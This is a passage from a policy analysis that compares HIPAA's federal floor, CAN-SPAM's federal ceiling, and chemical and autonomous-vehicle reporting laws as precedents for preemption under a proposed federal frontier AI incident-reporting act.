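Georgia had avoided the problem by amending a similar law in 2006. The amended law required a permission form that met HIPAA's standards, and let a surviving spouse act for the patient only if the estate had no executor or administrator. Georgia's supreme court upheld a widow's right to her husband's records under that law. Black was confident that Florida's legislature could also bring its law into line with HIPAA. A state that loses under a federal floor may therefore be able to keep its policy by amending its law.

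HIPAA permits disclosures that another law requires. Florida argued on appeal that its statute was such a law, so a nursing home could obey both. It had not made that argument in the trial court, and the appeals court declined to consider it, leaving the question open. If the argument is right, a state demand for records might seldom make compliance with HIPAA impossible, though a court could still find that the demand was an obstacle to the federal law.

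The Eleventh Circuit decided the nursing homes' lawsuit almost exactly ten years after most organizations had to start complying with the privacy rule. In *11th Circ. Ruling Charts HIPAA Preemption Road Map* (2013), a health lawyer at Holland & Knight called the case a good example of the difficulty and wrote that "the preemption analysis is never easy". A frontier developer could face the same kind of uncertainty and have to file an incident report within 72 hours, before a court could resolve it.

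### What states have added

Before the federal rule, state health privacy laws varied widely. HHS relied on a 1999 Georgetown University study, which found that few states protected medical records comprehensively. Many did not guarantee patients the right to see their own records. Patients in those states benefited mainly from the federal minimum, and a federal ceiling with the same protections would have helped them just as much.

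The floor mattered more in states that wanted stronger rules. HHS explains that a state law giving HIV patients' records more protection than HIPAA does will prevail even if the two conflict. States can also require faster access to records, and HHS's *How do I know if a state law is "more stringent" than* gives this as an example of a stricter rule. HIPAA normally allows a provider 30 days to respond to a patient's request, but California requires copies within 15 days, and Texas requires electronic records within 15 business days. A provider that meets the state deadline will normally meet the federal one too, so these laws often don't conflict with HIPAA and survive without anyone having to apply the stringency criteria.

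Texas also covers more people and organizations than HIPAA does. HIPAA applies to health plans, billing intermediaries and providers that send certain information electronically, and now to many of their contractors. A Texas law that took effect in 2012 covers almost anyone who collects, stores or uses identifiable health information for commercial or professional gain. Texas could extend coverage this way because HIPAA preempts only contrary state laws. A state could similarly try to require reports from AI developers below the federal computing threshold, but section 9 of the FRONTIER Act leaves it unclear whether that would be allowed.

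California provides the closest parallel to AI incident reporting. Since January 2009, it has required clinics and hospitals to tell the state health department when someone gains unauthorized access to patients' records. The next month, Congress created a national duty to report health data breaches. The federal law generally gives organizations up to 60 days after discovering a breach to notify patients, and to notify HHS if the breach affects 500 people or more.

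California kept its shorter deadline, so a hospital there may have to report the same breach to the state and federal governments at different times. The state first allowed five days, then extended the deadline to 15 business days. This is some evidence against the fear that states free to exceed a federal rule will only get stricter.

### How Congress raised the floor in 2009

The breach duty came from the HITECH Act, which Congress passed as part of the 2009 economic stimulus. HITECH also applied many of HIPAA's duties directly to contractors that handle records for hospitals and insurers. The 1996 Act had capped penalties at $100 per violation and $25,000 a year for violations of the same requirement. HITECH raised those caps to $50,000 and $1.5 million.

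Congress took nearly 13 years to make these changes, and in the meantime states could address weaknesses in the federal rules on their own. When Congress acted, it extended the existing preemption test to the new duties and left the floor in place. The floor's survival is only weak evidence that it works well, because Congress also leaves bad laws alone, but it shows that a floor can last without being replaced by a national ceiling.

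The HITECH Act also let state attorneys general sue over violations of the federal privacy rules. Connecticut brought the first such case in 2010, suing the insurer Health Net over a missing disk drive that held patients' records, and settled for $250,000. AAPC's *States Step Up as Federal HIPAA Enforcement Decreases*, a newsletter article for medical billing staff, quotes a consultant who thought attorneys general were "picking up the slack" where HHS had not acted decisively. He pointed to penalties of hundreds of thousands of dollars in Massachusetts and New York. His account suggests that shared enforcement was useful in some cases, but it doesn't show how often states acted when HHS would not have.

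Attorneys general work under limits much like those in the FRONTIER Act. They must normally notify HHS before suing, and they cannot bring a federal privacy claim while HHS is pursuing the same violation. Federal damages remain at the old level of $100 per violation, capped at $25,000 a year. But states kept their own privacy laws, so if a federal case blocks an attorney general's HIPAA claim, the state can often still sue under a state statute with its own penalties. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a state whose suit over a late incident report was on hold would have no reporting law of its own to sue under.

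### What different state rules cost

Differing state privacy rules can do the most damage when health care organizations need to exchange records. Suppose a patient from Ohio collapses in Florida. The emergency room needs her records quickly, but the Ohio hospital may hesitate to send them if it is unsure which state's rules on patient permission apply.

HHS paid for a large study of this problem in 2006 and 2007 by teams in 33 states and Puerto Rico. RTI International, the research institute that coordinated the work, reported that organizations disagreed about when they needed a patient's permission and often misunderstood how federal and state law fit together. Some refused to share records that the law allowed them to share. The study did not reliably estimate how much these differences cost, but it suggests that the floor caused confusion, in addition to the burden of the stricter protections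 themselves.

In a 2009 article, the economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker estimated that state laws restricting hospitals' disclosure of patient information reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic records by about a quarter. They explained that an electronic system is worth less to a hospital if it cannot easily exchange records with others. This is serious evidence that strict state privacy rules can slow a useful technology. However, the estimate measures the effect of having a strict law at all, and a strict national law could have reduced adoption just as much everywhere.

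Later work by Idris Adjerid and colleagues complicates the finding. They found in 2016 that privacy laws alone tended to hold back regional networks for exchanging health records, but that laws requiring patients' consent helped when states combined them with incentives to build the networks. Patients and providers may be more willing to take part in an exchange when they trust its safeguards.

Neither effect applies straightforwardly to frontier AI. A hospital's electronic records are less useful when other hospitals can't receive them, but Google's incident report is no less useful if OpenAI files under a different state's rules. The confusion RTI found is more relevant, because an AI developer would also have to work out which of several overlapping laws applied. However, the developer would be dealing with a few governments, not thousands of other organizations.

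### Restricting disclosure and requiring it

Privacy restrictions are easy to combine. As HHS put it in 1997, if either federal or state law forbids a disclosure, the provider should not make it. Reporting duties can combine similarly, with the developer filing a report if either government requires one.

A federal floor is harder to apply when one law requires disclosure of information that another protects, as in Florida. Under HIPAA, Florida's broad duty to disclose counted as the weaker protection, because HIPAA's purpose is to keep patients' information private. Under an AI reporting floor, a state duty to disclose more would usually count as stronger. But an AI law would also protect some information, such as the technical details of a theft of model weights. If federal law kept incident reports confidential and a state required developers to publish them, each government could claim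 that its own rule gave the public more protection. Congress would have to specify which kinds of disclosure a state may add and which kinds of confidentiality it must respect, because HIPAA's wording alone would not settle that dispute.

The regulated companies also differ in how many states' laws they face. A family doctor in Tampa has to compare HIPAA with Florida law and can usually ignore the other 49 states. A frontier developer offers its model everywhere and could have to follow every state's reporting law. HIPAA's record is therefore weaker evidence that a floor would work for frontier developers, since many of the people it regulates never face more than one state's rules. But national insurers and pharmacy chains do face many states' rules, and they have operated under the floor since 2003. A frontier developer can also afford lawyers far more easily than a small clinic, which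 still has to understand two laws.

National health companies can often apply different rules in different places. A pharmacy chain, for example, can follow Texas rules in its Texas stores and Ohio rules in its Ohio ones. An AI developer cannot easily train one version of a model under New York's safety standards and another under Illinois's, but it can send New York officials an earlier or more detailed incident report than it sends California's. Experience with HIPAA therefore supports a floor for incident reports more than one for audit standards, because a state's audit standards could lead a developer to change the same model for everyone.

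## CAN-SPAM as a federal ceiling

Congress chose a ceiling for commercial email. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets companies email advertisements to strangers until they ask them to stop, and it displaced a California law that would have required companies to get permission first. The Act still lets states prohibit "falsity or deception" in commercial email, but courts have disagreed for two decades about what those words cover.

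### California's consent rule and the federal Act

States began to regulate spam, or unsolicited commercial email, in the late 1990s. California became the third state to do so when it enacted two bills in September 1998, according to Thelen Reid's *California Enacts Two “Anti-Spam” Bills Targeting Unsolicited Email*. One let email providers sue bulk senders who ignored the providers' published policies. California also made advertisers put "ADV:" in the heading of unsolicited ads so that people could filter them. Washington State instead banned false or misleading subject lines. By the end of 2003, more than 30 states had spam laws.

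Spam kept growing anyway. In 2003 California's legislature wrote into the code its finding that spam made up roughly 40 percent of US email traffic (Justia, *2005 California Business and Professions Code Sections 17529-17529.9 E-mail Advertisers*, 2005). It responded with SB 186, which replaced the labeling requirement with a consent requirement and was signed by the governor on September 23 (Plural Policy, *SB 186*, 2003). From January 1, 2004, a company could not advertise in unsolicited email sent from California or to a California address unless the recipient had expressly agreed or already did business with it (FindLaw, *California's New Aggressive Anti-Spam Law*).

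Recipients, email providers and the state attorney general could seek damages. Security Sales &amp; Integration's *California Outlaws Spam* reported damages of up to $1,000 for each message and $1 million for each advertisement. In a statement published by Consumer Reports, a Consumers Union lawyer called the law "a model that should be adopted nationwide".

SB 186 would have affected senders far from California. A shop in Ohio with a list of 100,000 email addresses could not tell which ones belonged to Californians, so it would have had to get everyone's consent or risk a lawsuit. Congress gave this problem as a reason for a national rule. It found in CAN-SPAM that because "an electronic mail address does not specify a geographic location", law-abiding businesses had difficulty knowing which state's law to follow.

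The US Senate passed CAN-SPAM by 97 votes to 0 in October 2003, a month after California's governor signed SB 186. President Bush signed the Act on December 16, and it took effect on January 1, the day California's consent rule was due to start. SB 186 gave marketers a strong reason to want a federal law by the new year, but it was not the origin of the preemption clause, which a Senate committee had already explained in a July report while SB 186 was still before the California Assembly.

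Under the federal Act, a company may email anyone until that person objects. It must identify the message as an advertisement, give a postal address and a working way to opt out, and honor opt-out requests within ten business days. The Act also prohibits deceptive subject lines and false header information (the data showing who sent a message and from where). Federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue, but ordinary recipients cannot. Californians therefore lost both the consent rule and their right to sue over unwanted ads.

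Preemption did not repeal SB 186, whose central section remains in the state code, as Counsel Stack's *California § 17529.2* (2026) shows. That section could probably take effect if Congress lifted the ceiling.

### What the clause bars and what it saves

CAN-SPAM's preemption clause, 15 U.S.C. § 7707(b) (Government Publishing Office, 2010), displaces any state or local law that "expressly regulates the use of electronic mail to send commercial messages". This includes laws that require consent or an "ADV:" label.

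CAN-SPAM's preemption clause exempts state laws "to the extent that" they prohibit falsity or deception in any part of a commercial message or its attachments. Courts therefore have to assess a statute's provisions separately. SB 186's consent rule was preempted, but its separate ban on forged headers and misleading subject lines could survive.

State laws that are not specific to email, such as trespass, contract and tort law, stay in force whether or not they concern deception. So do state laws on fraud or computer crime. According to the text on GovInfo, Section 7707 also leaves internet providers free to refuse to carry messages, so the new federal right to send spam did not threaten the companies that filter it.

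The Senate committee wanted one national standard for the content of commercial email, but it did not think state laws against deception would undermine that standard. It wrote that such laws target conduct that a legitimate business "would not be engaging in anyway". That is true of forged headers, but less true of a subject line saying a sale ends tonight when the store may extend it tomorrow.

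### The first fights over "falsity or deception"

In most states, someone who sues over a lie must prove that the statement was false, that it was material (important enough to affect a reasonable person's decision), and that they relied on it and suffered a loss. State spam laws often require less, so courts have had to decide whether such a law still counts as a ban on "falsity or deception".

In *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics Inc* (2006), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that CAN-SPAM displaced Oklahoma's law as applied to immaterial misstatements. Mummagraphics, an Oklahoma company that provided online services, had complained of errors in the headers of eleven travel advertisements, including a sender's address that did not work, but the messages also told recipients how to reach the sender. According to Loeb & Loeb's *CAN-SPAM Update* (2006), the court reasoned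 that Congress had not meant to penalize "bare errors" and that a state that did so would undermine the federal standard.

A savings clause can be of little help to plaintiffs. CAN-SPAM preserves trespass law, but Mummagraphics also lost its trespass claim in the same case because it had no evidence that eleven messages placed a meaningful burden on its computers.

The law professor Goldman (2006), in *Fourth Circuit Rejects Anti-Spam Lawsuit*, read the Fourth Circuit's decision as limiting the exception to fraud and other tortious misrepresentation. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and Washington, also read the exception narrowly in *Gordon, et al v. Virtumundo Inc, et al* (2009). James Gordon had sued an online marketer under Washington's law over domain names that did not make clear who had sent its emails. One address began with "CriminalJustice". The court held that using such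 domain names was not "traditionally tortious or wrongful conduct", so federal law displaced the claim, as Inside Class Actions' *Recent Class Actions Under State Anti-Spam Laws Target Retail Email Marketing Practices* (2025) explains.

By May 2009 lower courts were already divided, with a slight majority of rulings favoring preemption, according to *Expansive Preemption of State Anti-Spam Laws Is Curtailed* (2009), a post on Eric Goldman's blog. In one of the rulings favoring preemption, *Hypertouch v. ValueClick*, a Los Angeles trial judge rejected claims that an email provider with about 100 customers had brought under SB 186's ban on deceptive advertising. The California Court of Appeal reversed in 2011, holding that CAN-SPAM did not preempt the claims. It also held advertisers strictly liable for deceptive emails that promote them, even if they did not know about the deception, according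 to Loeb & Loeb's *California Appeals Court Issues Important Ruling on Commercial E-mail* (2011).

State courts do not have to follow federal appeals courts on questions of federal law, so the same clause can mean one thing in California's state courts and another in the federal courts there. National Law Review's *RETURN TO SENDER* still finds federal courts much quicker than California's to dismiss spam claims.

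### The subject-line suits after *Brown v. Old Navy*

The dispute became more important on April 17, 2025, when the Washington Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Old Navy*. Old Navy had allegedly advertised sales as about to end and then extended them. A federal judge had asked the court whether the state's 1998 Commercial Electronic Mail Act (CEMA) covered every false subject line or only those that disguised an email's commercial purpose. The court held, five to four, that the law prohibits any false or misleading information in a subject line (Fenwick's *Washington Supreme Court Expands Email Subject Line Restrictions Under CEMA*).

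*CEMA-ingly Endless Litigation* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) counts 105 suits filed under the Washington law in the following year. Sheridan, Brooks and their colleagues are defense lawyers who were handling more than a dozen of the cases, and they lobbied to change the law. The potential damages explain the sudden interest. In the lawyers' example, at $500 for each email, one message to 5,000 Washington residents could cost the sender $2.5 million, and one such message a month for four years could cost $120 million. As far as the lawyers knew, no plaintiff claimed to have read any of the emails.

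Most defendants argued that CAN-SPAM displaced these claims. Federal trial courts had rejected that argument in at least four Washington cases by March 2026, according to Inside Class Actions' *District Courts Appear Skeptical of CAN-SPAM Preemption and Constitutional Challenges to CEMA* (2026). But courts considering different state laws have accepted this argument in some cases and rejected it in others.

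| Case in 2026 | State law | What the email allegedly misrepresented | Did CAN-SPAM displace the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ma v. Nike* (January) | Washington | How long a sale would last | No |
| *Liss v. Skechers* (May) | Washington | How long a sale would last | No |
| *Johnson v. Ulta* (September) | Indiana | The conditions on gifts and discounts | No |
| *Garcia v. Warby Parker* (October) | California | Who sent it, and the full price of glasses | Yes |
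| *Laplante v. First Premier Home Warranty* | California | Who sent it, and an offer of free service | Yes |

In *Harrison Ma v. Nike, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington reasoned that Congress would have used the word "fraud" in the exception if it had meant only fraud, because it used that word in the next subsection. A plaintiff therefore did not have to show that he relied on the email or lost money. The court distinguished *Gordon*, which concerned a sender's identity rather than a sale.

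The federal court in Indiana went further and called both *Omega* and *Gordon* "unpersuasive", according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Email Subject Line Litigation Update* (2026). It disagreed with an Illinois federal court, which in 2011 had found a claim about a misleading subject line preempted. But it held that judges must read a subject line together with the rest of the email, so a retailer can still defend itself by pointing to the fine print.

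In *Garcia*, a federal judge in California applied *Gordon* and asked whether each alleged deception was material. She decided that "Rx glasses starting at $95" was not materially false merely because some lenses cost more, according to Legal 500's *SPAM CLAIMS FALL FLAT* (2026). Warby Parker's case and Nike's may differ mostly in their facts, since a false deadline is easier to call deceptive than an incomplete price. But the judges also disagree about how serious a falsehood must be for a state claim to escape preemption.

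The Ninth Circuit may settle some of this in *Montes v. Penney OpCo*, which was still pending in the fall of 2026. The retailer argues that federal law displaces the claim because the plaintiff never alleged that she saw its emails. A ruling in its favor could end many of the suits, according to Mondaq's *Washington CEMA Claims*. Trial judges have paused some cases until the decision and returned others to state court (Riley, 2026, *Home Depot, Keurig Spam Suits Paused For 9th Circ. Ruling*).

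The Ninth Circuit might not decide the preemption question. The trial court dismissed the case because the plaintiff had not shown a concrete injury, which the Constitution requires in federal court. If the Ninth Circuit agrees, it could leave preemption to Washington's state courts.

Washington's legislature acted faster. In March 2026, eleven months after *Brown*, it cut the damages to $100 per email and limited liability to senders who knew the subject line was misleading. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Washington's Courts and Legislature Are Pushing Back* finds that plaintiffs' lawyers are now turning to California, Florida, Indiana and Maryland. Indiana's damages are still $500 per email.

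So the ceiling settled the question of consent, because no state can now require a company to get permission before it emails an ad, but it did not give marketers a single national standard. Disputes moved to the exception, and the stakes there were high enough that both sides were still litigating more than two decades after the Act took effect. Washington's rule has also influenced emails sent elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *Washington Court Expands Liability for Misleading Retail Emails* advised national retailers to follow the stricter state laws, since they usually send the same campaign to the whole country.

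A ceiling on frontier AI reporting would probably produce similar disputes over which state claims it blocks. The FRONTIER Act would leave general laws against deception in force, so a state that could no longer demand a safety plan might sue a developer for publishing a misleading one. In a dispute like the one over the price of Warby Parker's glasses, the state might complain that the plan left out a known danger, and the developer would answer that the state was in effect demanding a new disclosure.

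A frontier AI law would lead to far fewer such cases than CAN-SPAM, because only a few companies build frontier models, and the plaintiffs would usually be state officials rather than millions of email recipients. With fewer rulings, companies and states might wait longer to learn what an exception covers. Congress could avoid part of the problem by stating whether an omission counts as deception and whether it must be material.

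### What happened to spam

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal enforcer, gave Congress a fairly favorable account of the Act in December 2005. It reported that legitimate marketers had largely adopted the required practices and that government agencies and internet providers had brought more than 50 cases. In an FTC test earlier that year, about nine in ten large online retailers honored every opt-out request.

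Compliance looked much worse among senders of ordinary spam. Galen Grimes's 2007 computing journal article, *Compliance with the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003*, checked samples of unsolicited email against the Act's requirements and found that few messages met them. The two findings are compatible because a well-known retailer has a reputation and assets to protect, while a spammer who sends fake medicine ads through hijacked computers has little to fear from a rule about unsubscribe links.

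The FTC has continued to bring a small number of CAN-SPAM cases, with modest penalties. In 2024 the security-camera company Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million, which the agency described as its largest penalty under the Act. The FTC reviewed its CAN-SPAM rule in 2019 and kept it unchanged.

Spam first grew and then shrank as a share of email. The security company Symantec put it at almost 90 percent in 2010 and just under half in June 2015. Neither figure is directly comparable with California's figure of 40 percent for 2003, because companies that filter email count spam at different points and for different customers.

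None of this evidence can isolate the effect of preemption. The ceiling applied in every state from the same day, so there are no states without it to compare. SB 186's consent rule never operated, so nobody knows how strictly California would have enforced it. Email filters also improved over the same years. In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a hosting company that spammers used, and global spam fell by more than half within days. It recovered over the following months. A change that large would hide any ordinary effect of a statute.

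As a rough comparison, the European Union required its members to adopt a consent rule for marketing email to individuals by the end of October 2003, with an exception for existing customers. Europeans kept receiving large amounts of spam, much of it from abroad, so SB 186 would probably have done little about criminal spam either. It might have reduced lawful advertising from known companies, but figures for total spam do not measure that.

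The effect of a ceiling on AI reporting could be even harder to measure. Researchers could test compliance with CAN-SPAM by reading emails, but outsiders may be unable to tell when a developer fails to report that its model escaped control.

### HIPAA, CAN-SPAM and frontier AI compared

CAN-SPAM's ceiling and HIPAA's floor differ on four points that bear on which design suits frontier AI reporting.

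| | HIPAA's privacy rules | CAN-SPAM | Frontier AI reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Hundreds of thousands of providers and insurers, many of them operating in one state | Anyone who sends commercial email, including anonymous senders abroad | Perhaps five to twelve companies, most of them well known |
| Can they tell which state's law applies? | Usually, from where they treat the patient | Rarely in 2003; large retailers often can today | Usually; a developer selling nationwide can plan for every state's law |
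| Strength of the federal rule | New rights for many patients, but weaker than some state laws | Weaker than California's consent rule | July bill stricter than the three state laws on most points |
| Room for later state action | States may add protections | Only within the exceptions | Very little on the three covered subjects under the July text; any stricter duty under a floor |

A federal ceiling saves more work when the law covers many companies. A small business that emailed customers in 2003 could not study more than 30 state spam laws, and the ceiling spared it that work. A large frontier developer needs that relief much less.

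The best argument for CAN-SPAM's ceiling was that in 2003 senders often couldn't tell which state a recipient lived in, so to obey one state's law they had to follow it everywhere. That argument barely applies to frontier AI. The problem has eased even for email, because a retailer that ships goods knows where its customers live. According to Inside Class Actions, courts have held that sorting recipients by state doesn't substantially burden interstate commerce. A frontier developer doesn't need to sort users at all, because it reports to governments rather than to users. Audit standards are the exception, since one state's standard could affect users everywhere, much as SB 186 would have affected people on mailing lists outside California.

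The FRONTIER Act would set a stronger federal rule, relative to state law, than CAN-SPAM did. CAN-SPAM replaced a California law that would have required consent with a right to opt out, so Californians lost protection on the first day. The July bill is stricter than the three state frontier laws on most points, so residents of those states would mostly start with stronger rules. CAN-SPAM would be a closer precedent if negotiations weakened the federal duties but kept the ceiling.

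Even strong federal duties can go out of date. Congress has not changed CAN-SPAM's central opt-out rule since 2003, and a state that thinks the rule is inadequate still cannot require senders to get consent first. HIPAA set a floor, so states could go further without waiting for Congress. The July text would make states depend on Congress for stronger frontier reporting rules, just as CAN-SPAM makes them depend on it for a consent requirement.

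## Overlapping federal and state reporting in chemicals, self-driving cars and health insurance

Frontier AI laws make companies report to governments, so other reporting laws are closer precedents than HIPAA, which mainly limits what doctors and insurers may disclose, or CAN-SPAM, which limits what advertisers may send. Chemical plants already report toxic releases to federal, state and local officials, and companies that run self-driving cars report crashes to both the federal government and California. Vermont wanted employer health plans to report to it as well as to the Labor Department, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that the state could not require this.

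### Toxic releases

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The next summer, a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to the hospital. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 (EPCRA). The law requires a plant that accidentally releases a dangerous amount of a listed chemical to notify state and local emergency officials immediately. The plant must usually also notify a federal response center under a separate statute. Many plants must also report to both the EPA and the state each year how much of each listed chemical they released. The EPA publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory.

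EPCRA does not "preempt any State or local law", according to the text on GovInfo, with one exception for safety data sheets, which describe a chemical's hazards. Under the U.S. Code (2008), a state that passed its data-sheet law after August 1, 1985, must accept a sheet identical in content and format to the federal one, but it may ask for supplementary information.

A plant must file the federal report even if its state has a similar law. The EPA's *Can state and local laws supersede EPCRA?* describes the federal duties as minimum standards that the agency has no authority to waive. The EPA has reduced duplication by forwarding electronic copies of the annual report to states that join its data exchange.

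Several states went further than Congress. Since 1989, Massachusetts has required large users of toxic chemicals to report how much they use, as well as how much they release, and to plan how to use less. New Jersey also collects figures on use. California's reporting thresholds for stored chemicals are much lower than the federal ones, generally 500 pounds for a solid, compared with 10,000 pounds for most hazardous chemicals. By 2005, Massachusetts plants were using about 40 percent less toxic material than in 1990, after adjusting for production. But the state also charged fees and offered technical help, so the drop is hard to attribute to reporting alone.

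The federal rules have both expanded and contracted. The EPA added nearly 300 chemicals to the inventory in 1994, and Congress added more than 170 PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals used in nonstick pans and firefighting foam, in 2019. But in December 2006, the EPA let more plants file a short form that gave no quantities. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that about 3,500 plants could stop reporting any quantities.

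California responded in 2007 with a law that made plants in the state keep reporting under the old thresholds. Twelve states, including California, also sued the EPA. Congress restored the earlier federal rules in March 2009. California could act as a backstop when the EPA weakened the reporting duty because EPCRA sets a floor. But most states passed no such law, so their residents had to wait for Congress.

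Under section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, California could not respond in that way. If the Under Secretary issued a regulation requiring fewer details in incident reports, a state law requiring the omitted details would impose an additional reporting duty in a covered subject area.

Sending a report to more offices does not ensure that any of them will use it. A fertilizer company in West, Texas, had told state and local officials that it stored up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, but it had not told the Department of Homeland Security, although a separate federal rule required it to. In April 2013 the plant caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. Even though state and local officials had been told about the chemical, the responders went in without adequate training for an explosion of that kind. A second recipient of frontier AI reports would likewise be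 useful only if its staff could understand them and knew whom to warn.

EPCRA has required parallel federal and state reporting for four decades, which shows that the arrangement can work. But a chemical plant stays in one place. It reports to one state and a few local bodies, and the people living nearby have an obvious need for the information. A stolen model could do harm in any state, so every state has some reason to ask for the report, but none has a special claim to it. EPCRA is therefore better evidence that a developer can report to the federal government and California than that it should report to all 50 states.

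### How Congress separated chemical restrictions from chemical reports

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) lets the EPA require tests of industrial chemicals and restrict dangerous ones. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the agency's asbestos ban. After that, the EPA rarely tried to restrict existing chemicals under the Act, and states increasingly passed their own restrictions. Manufacturers came to favor a stronger federal law that would also limit the states.

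Congress then argued over how much state law to displace. A Senate bill would have blocked new state restrictions on a chemical during the EPA's assessment of it, which could take several years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption in Proposed Amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2015). The House bill might have preempted somewhat more state law when the EPA acted on new chemicals and new uses. A third bill, S. 725, would have removed TSCA's express preemption.

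The amendment that became law in June 2016 is a compromise. Congressional Research Service (2018) describes its preemption as limited, since the law generally preserves long-standing state requirements and allows waivers for some others. States may restrict a chemical until the EPA deals with that chemical. If the agency finds that it poses no unreasonable risk, or issues a final rule on it, states may no longer restrict it for the uses and risks that the agency considered.

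A shorter freeze applies earlier in the process. Once the EPA has defined what it will study about a high-priority chemical, states may not adopt new restrictions on it until the agency publishes its evaluation. If the EPA misses its deadline, normally three years with a possible six-month extension, the freeze ends and states may adopt restrictions again.

Congress treated information differently, and section 2617(d) of the U.S. Code (2020) lets a state keep or adopt a "reporting, monitoring, or other information obligation" that federal law does not otherwise impose. TSCA blocks some duplicate demands. A state may not require a company to develop information that would probably match what the EPA has already ordered, or to give notice of a new use if the EPA already requires that notice. A state requirement identical to a federal one can remain in force, but the state and the EPA may not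 both impose a full penalty for the same violation.

The table compares how these rules and the July text of the FRONTIER Act would treat four kinds of state law, assuming that "new" in section 9 means "additional."

| State law on chemicals | Under TSCA | Similar state law on frontier AI | Under the July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| An annual report on how much of a chemical a plant uses, which no federal law requires | Allowed | Advance notice of large training runs, to monitor catastrophic risk | Barred |
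| A toxicity test likely to repeat one the EPA has ordered | Barred | A second audit of the same safeguards | Barred |
| A duty identical to the EPA's, with state penalties | Allowed, with limits on double penalties | The federal reporting duty, with an added state penalty | Unclear |
| A restriction on a use that the EPA has already regulated | Usually barred | A ban on releasing a model without a particular safeguard | Not expressly barred |

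TSCA limits states' power to restrict a chemical but preserves their power to collect information about it. Section 9 nearly reverses this, limiting the information states can collect about catastrophic risk without expressly stopping them from regulating models. TSCA's approach better fits Glicksman and Levy's test for a ceiling, because a state restriction, unlike a request for information, can force a national manufacturer to reformulate its product.

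States have not always found it easy to require reports on chemicals. In 2021 Maine passed a law that would have made manufacturers report every product with intentionally added PFAS. The state postponed the requirement and then repealed most of it in 2024, before the general deadline. Minnesota passed a similar law in 2023 and has also postponed its first reports. Manufacturers complained that they could not trace these chemicals through long chains of suppliers. Reporting requirements can therefore be expensive to meet, even when they leave the product unchanged. But Maine and Minnesota corrected or delayed theirs without waiting for Congress.

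TSCA's exception for information would leave a gap if Congress copied it into an AI law. The exception covers duties "not otherwise required" by federal law, so it would protect a state's demand for advance notice of training runs but not its demand for a copy of the federal incident report. That matters little under TSCA, which blocks only particular kinds of duplicate information. But a law with a broad bar like section 9 would block the demand for a copy unless Congress explicitly exempted it.

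The comparison is also weaker because the EPA can study one chemical at a time, and its decision on a solvent can remain useful for years, whereas developers replace frontier models every few months. If state powers depended on a finished federal review of each model, the model might be obsolete before anyone knew which law applied. TSCA's deadlines would be easier to adapt, since Congress could lift part of the ceiling on state incident-reporting requirements if the Under Secretary failed to issue required rules on time.

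### Who collects reports on self-driving cars

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles under a standing general order that names each company it binds. The order covers fully automated systems, such as Waymo's robotaxis, and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a person supervises. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) counted 106 named companies in May. That is far more than the five to twelve likely frontier developers, but far fewer than the businesses that HIPAA or CAN-SPAM covers.

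Under the version of the order in force in 2026, a company must report a crash within five calendar days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag opens, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For fully automated vehicles, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs towing after the crash. The company must report less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles by the 15th of the next month.

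The five days start when the company hears of a crash from any source, even if it has not verified the account. NHTSA prefers an early, possibly mistaken report to a later one because evidence is fresh soon after a crash. Frontier AI laws could borrow this rule. A developer may take weeks to be certain whether its model has escaped control, and a deadline that starts only then could delay the report a long time.

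At the start of 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) still required companies testing automated vehicles to report a collision on its own form within 10 days, under the older rule in *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.48*. For the same crash, a company could have to file a report with NHTSA on day five and a differently formatted one with California on day ten. The rule did not apply to companies that had moved from testing to commercial service, although the DMV received their crash data anyway.

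On April 28 the DMV replaced these rules. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must now give the DMV crash data in the format the federal government uses, whatever permit they hold. If NHTSA revokes its reporting requirement, companies must keep reporting to California in the same format. Revocation was plausible, since Reuters had reported in December 2024 that President Trump's transition team wanted to end federal crash reporting.

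The new rules also cover events that the federal order leaves out:

| Event or information | NHTSA's order | California's 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Crash that injures someone badly enough to go to hospital | Report within five days | Report in the federal format |
| Driverless car stuck in a traffic lane without a crash | No report | Report, including how long it was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle |
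| Sudden hard braking without a crash | No report | Report during testing, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more |
| System failure that makes a test driver take over | No report unless there is a crash | Report |
| Total miles driven | Not collected routinely | Report |

California also dropped a long-standing reporting requirement. Companies no longer have to list every "disengagement", when a test driver takes control or the automated system shuts down. The state could have kept this duty but eased it, as it did when it extended its deadline for reporting health data breaches.

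Some California deadlines remain separate from the federal ones. Since July 1, police officers have been able to give a company a notice when its driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech. If the officer marks the notice as urgent, the company must instead pass it to the DMV within 24 hours, according to the California State Assembly paper. NHTSA has no equivalent channel for traffic offenses.

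#### What the reports cost

NHTSA expects a crash report to take two hours of staff time, one hour from an engineer and 20 minutes each from an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager. For the whole industry, it forecasts 9,574 new and updated reports a year, taking 19,208 hours. That is 39 percent less than its previous estimate of 31,319 hours, partly because the agency dropped duplicate reports of the same crash and monthly filings from companies with nothing to report.

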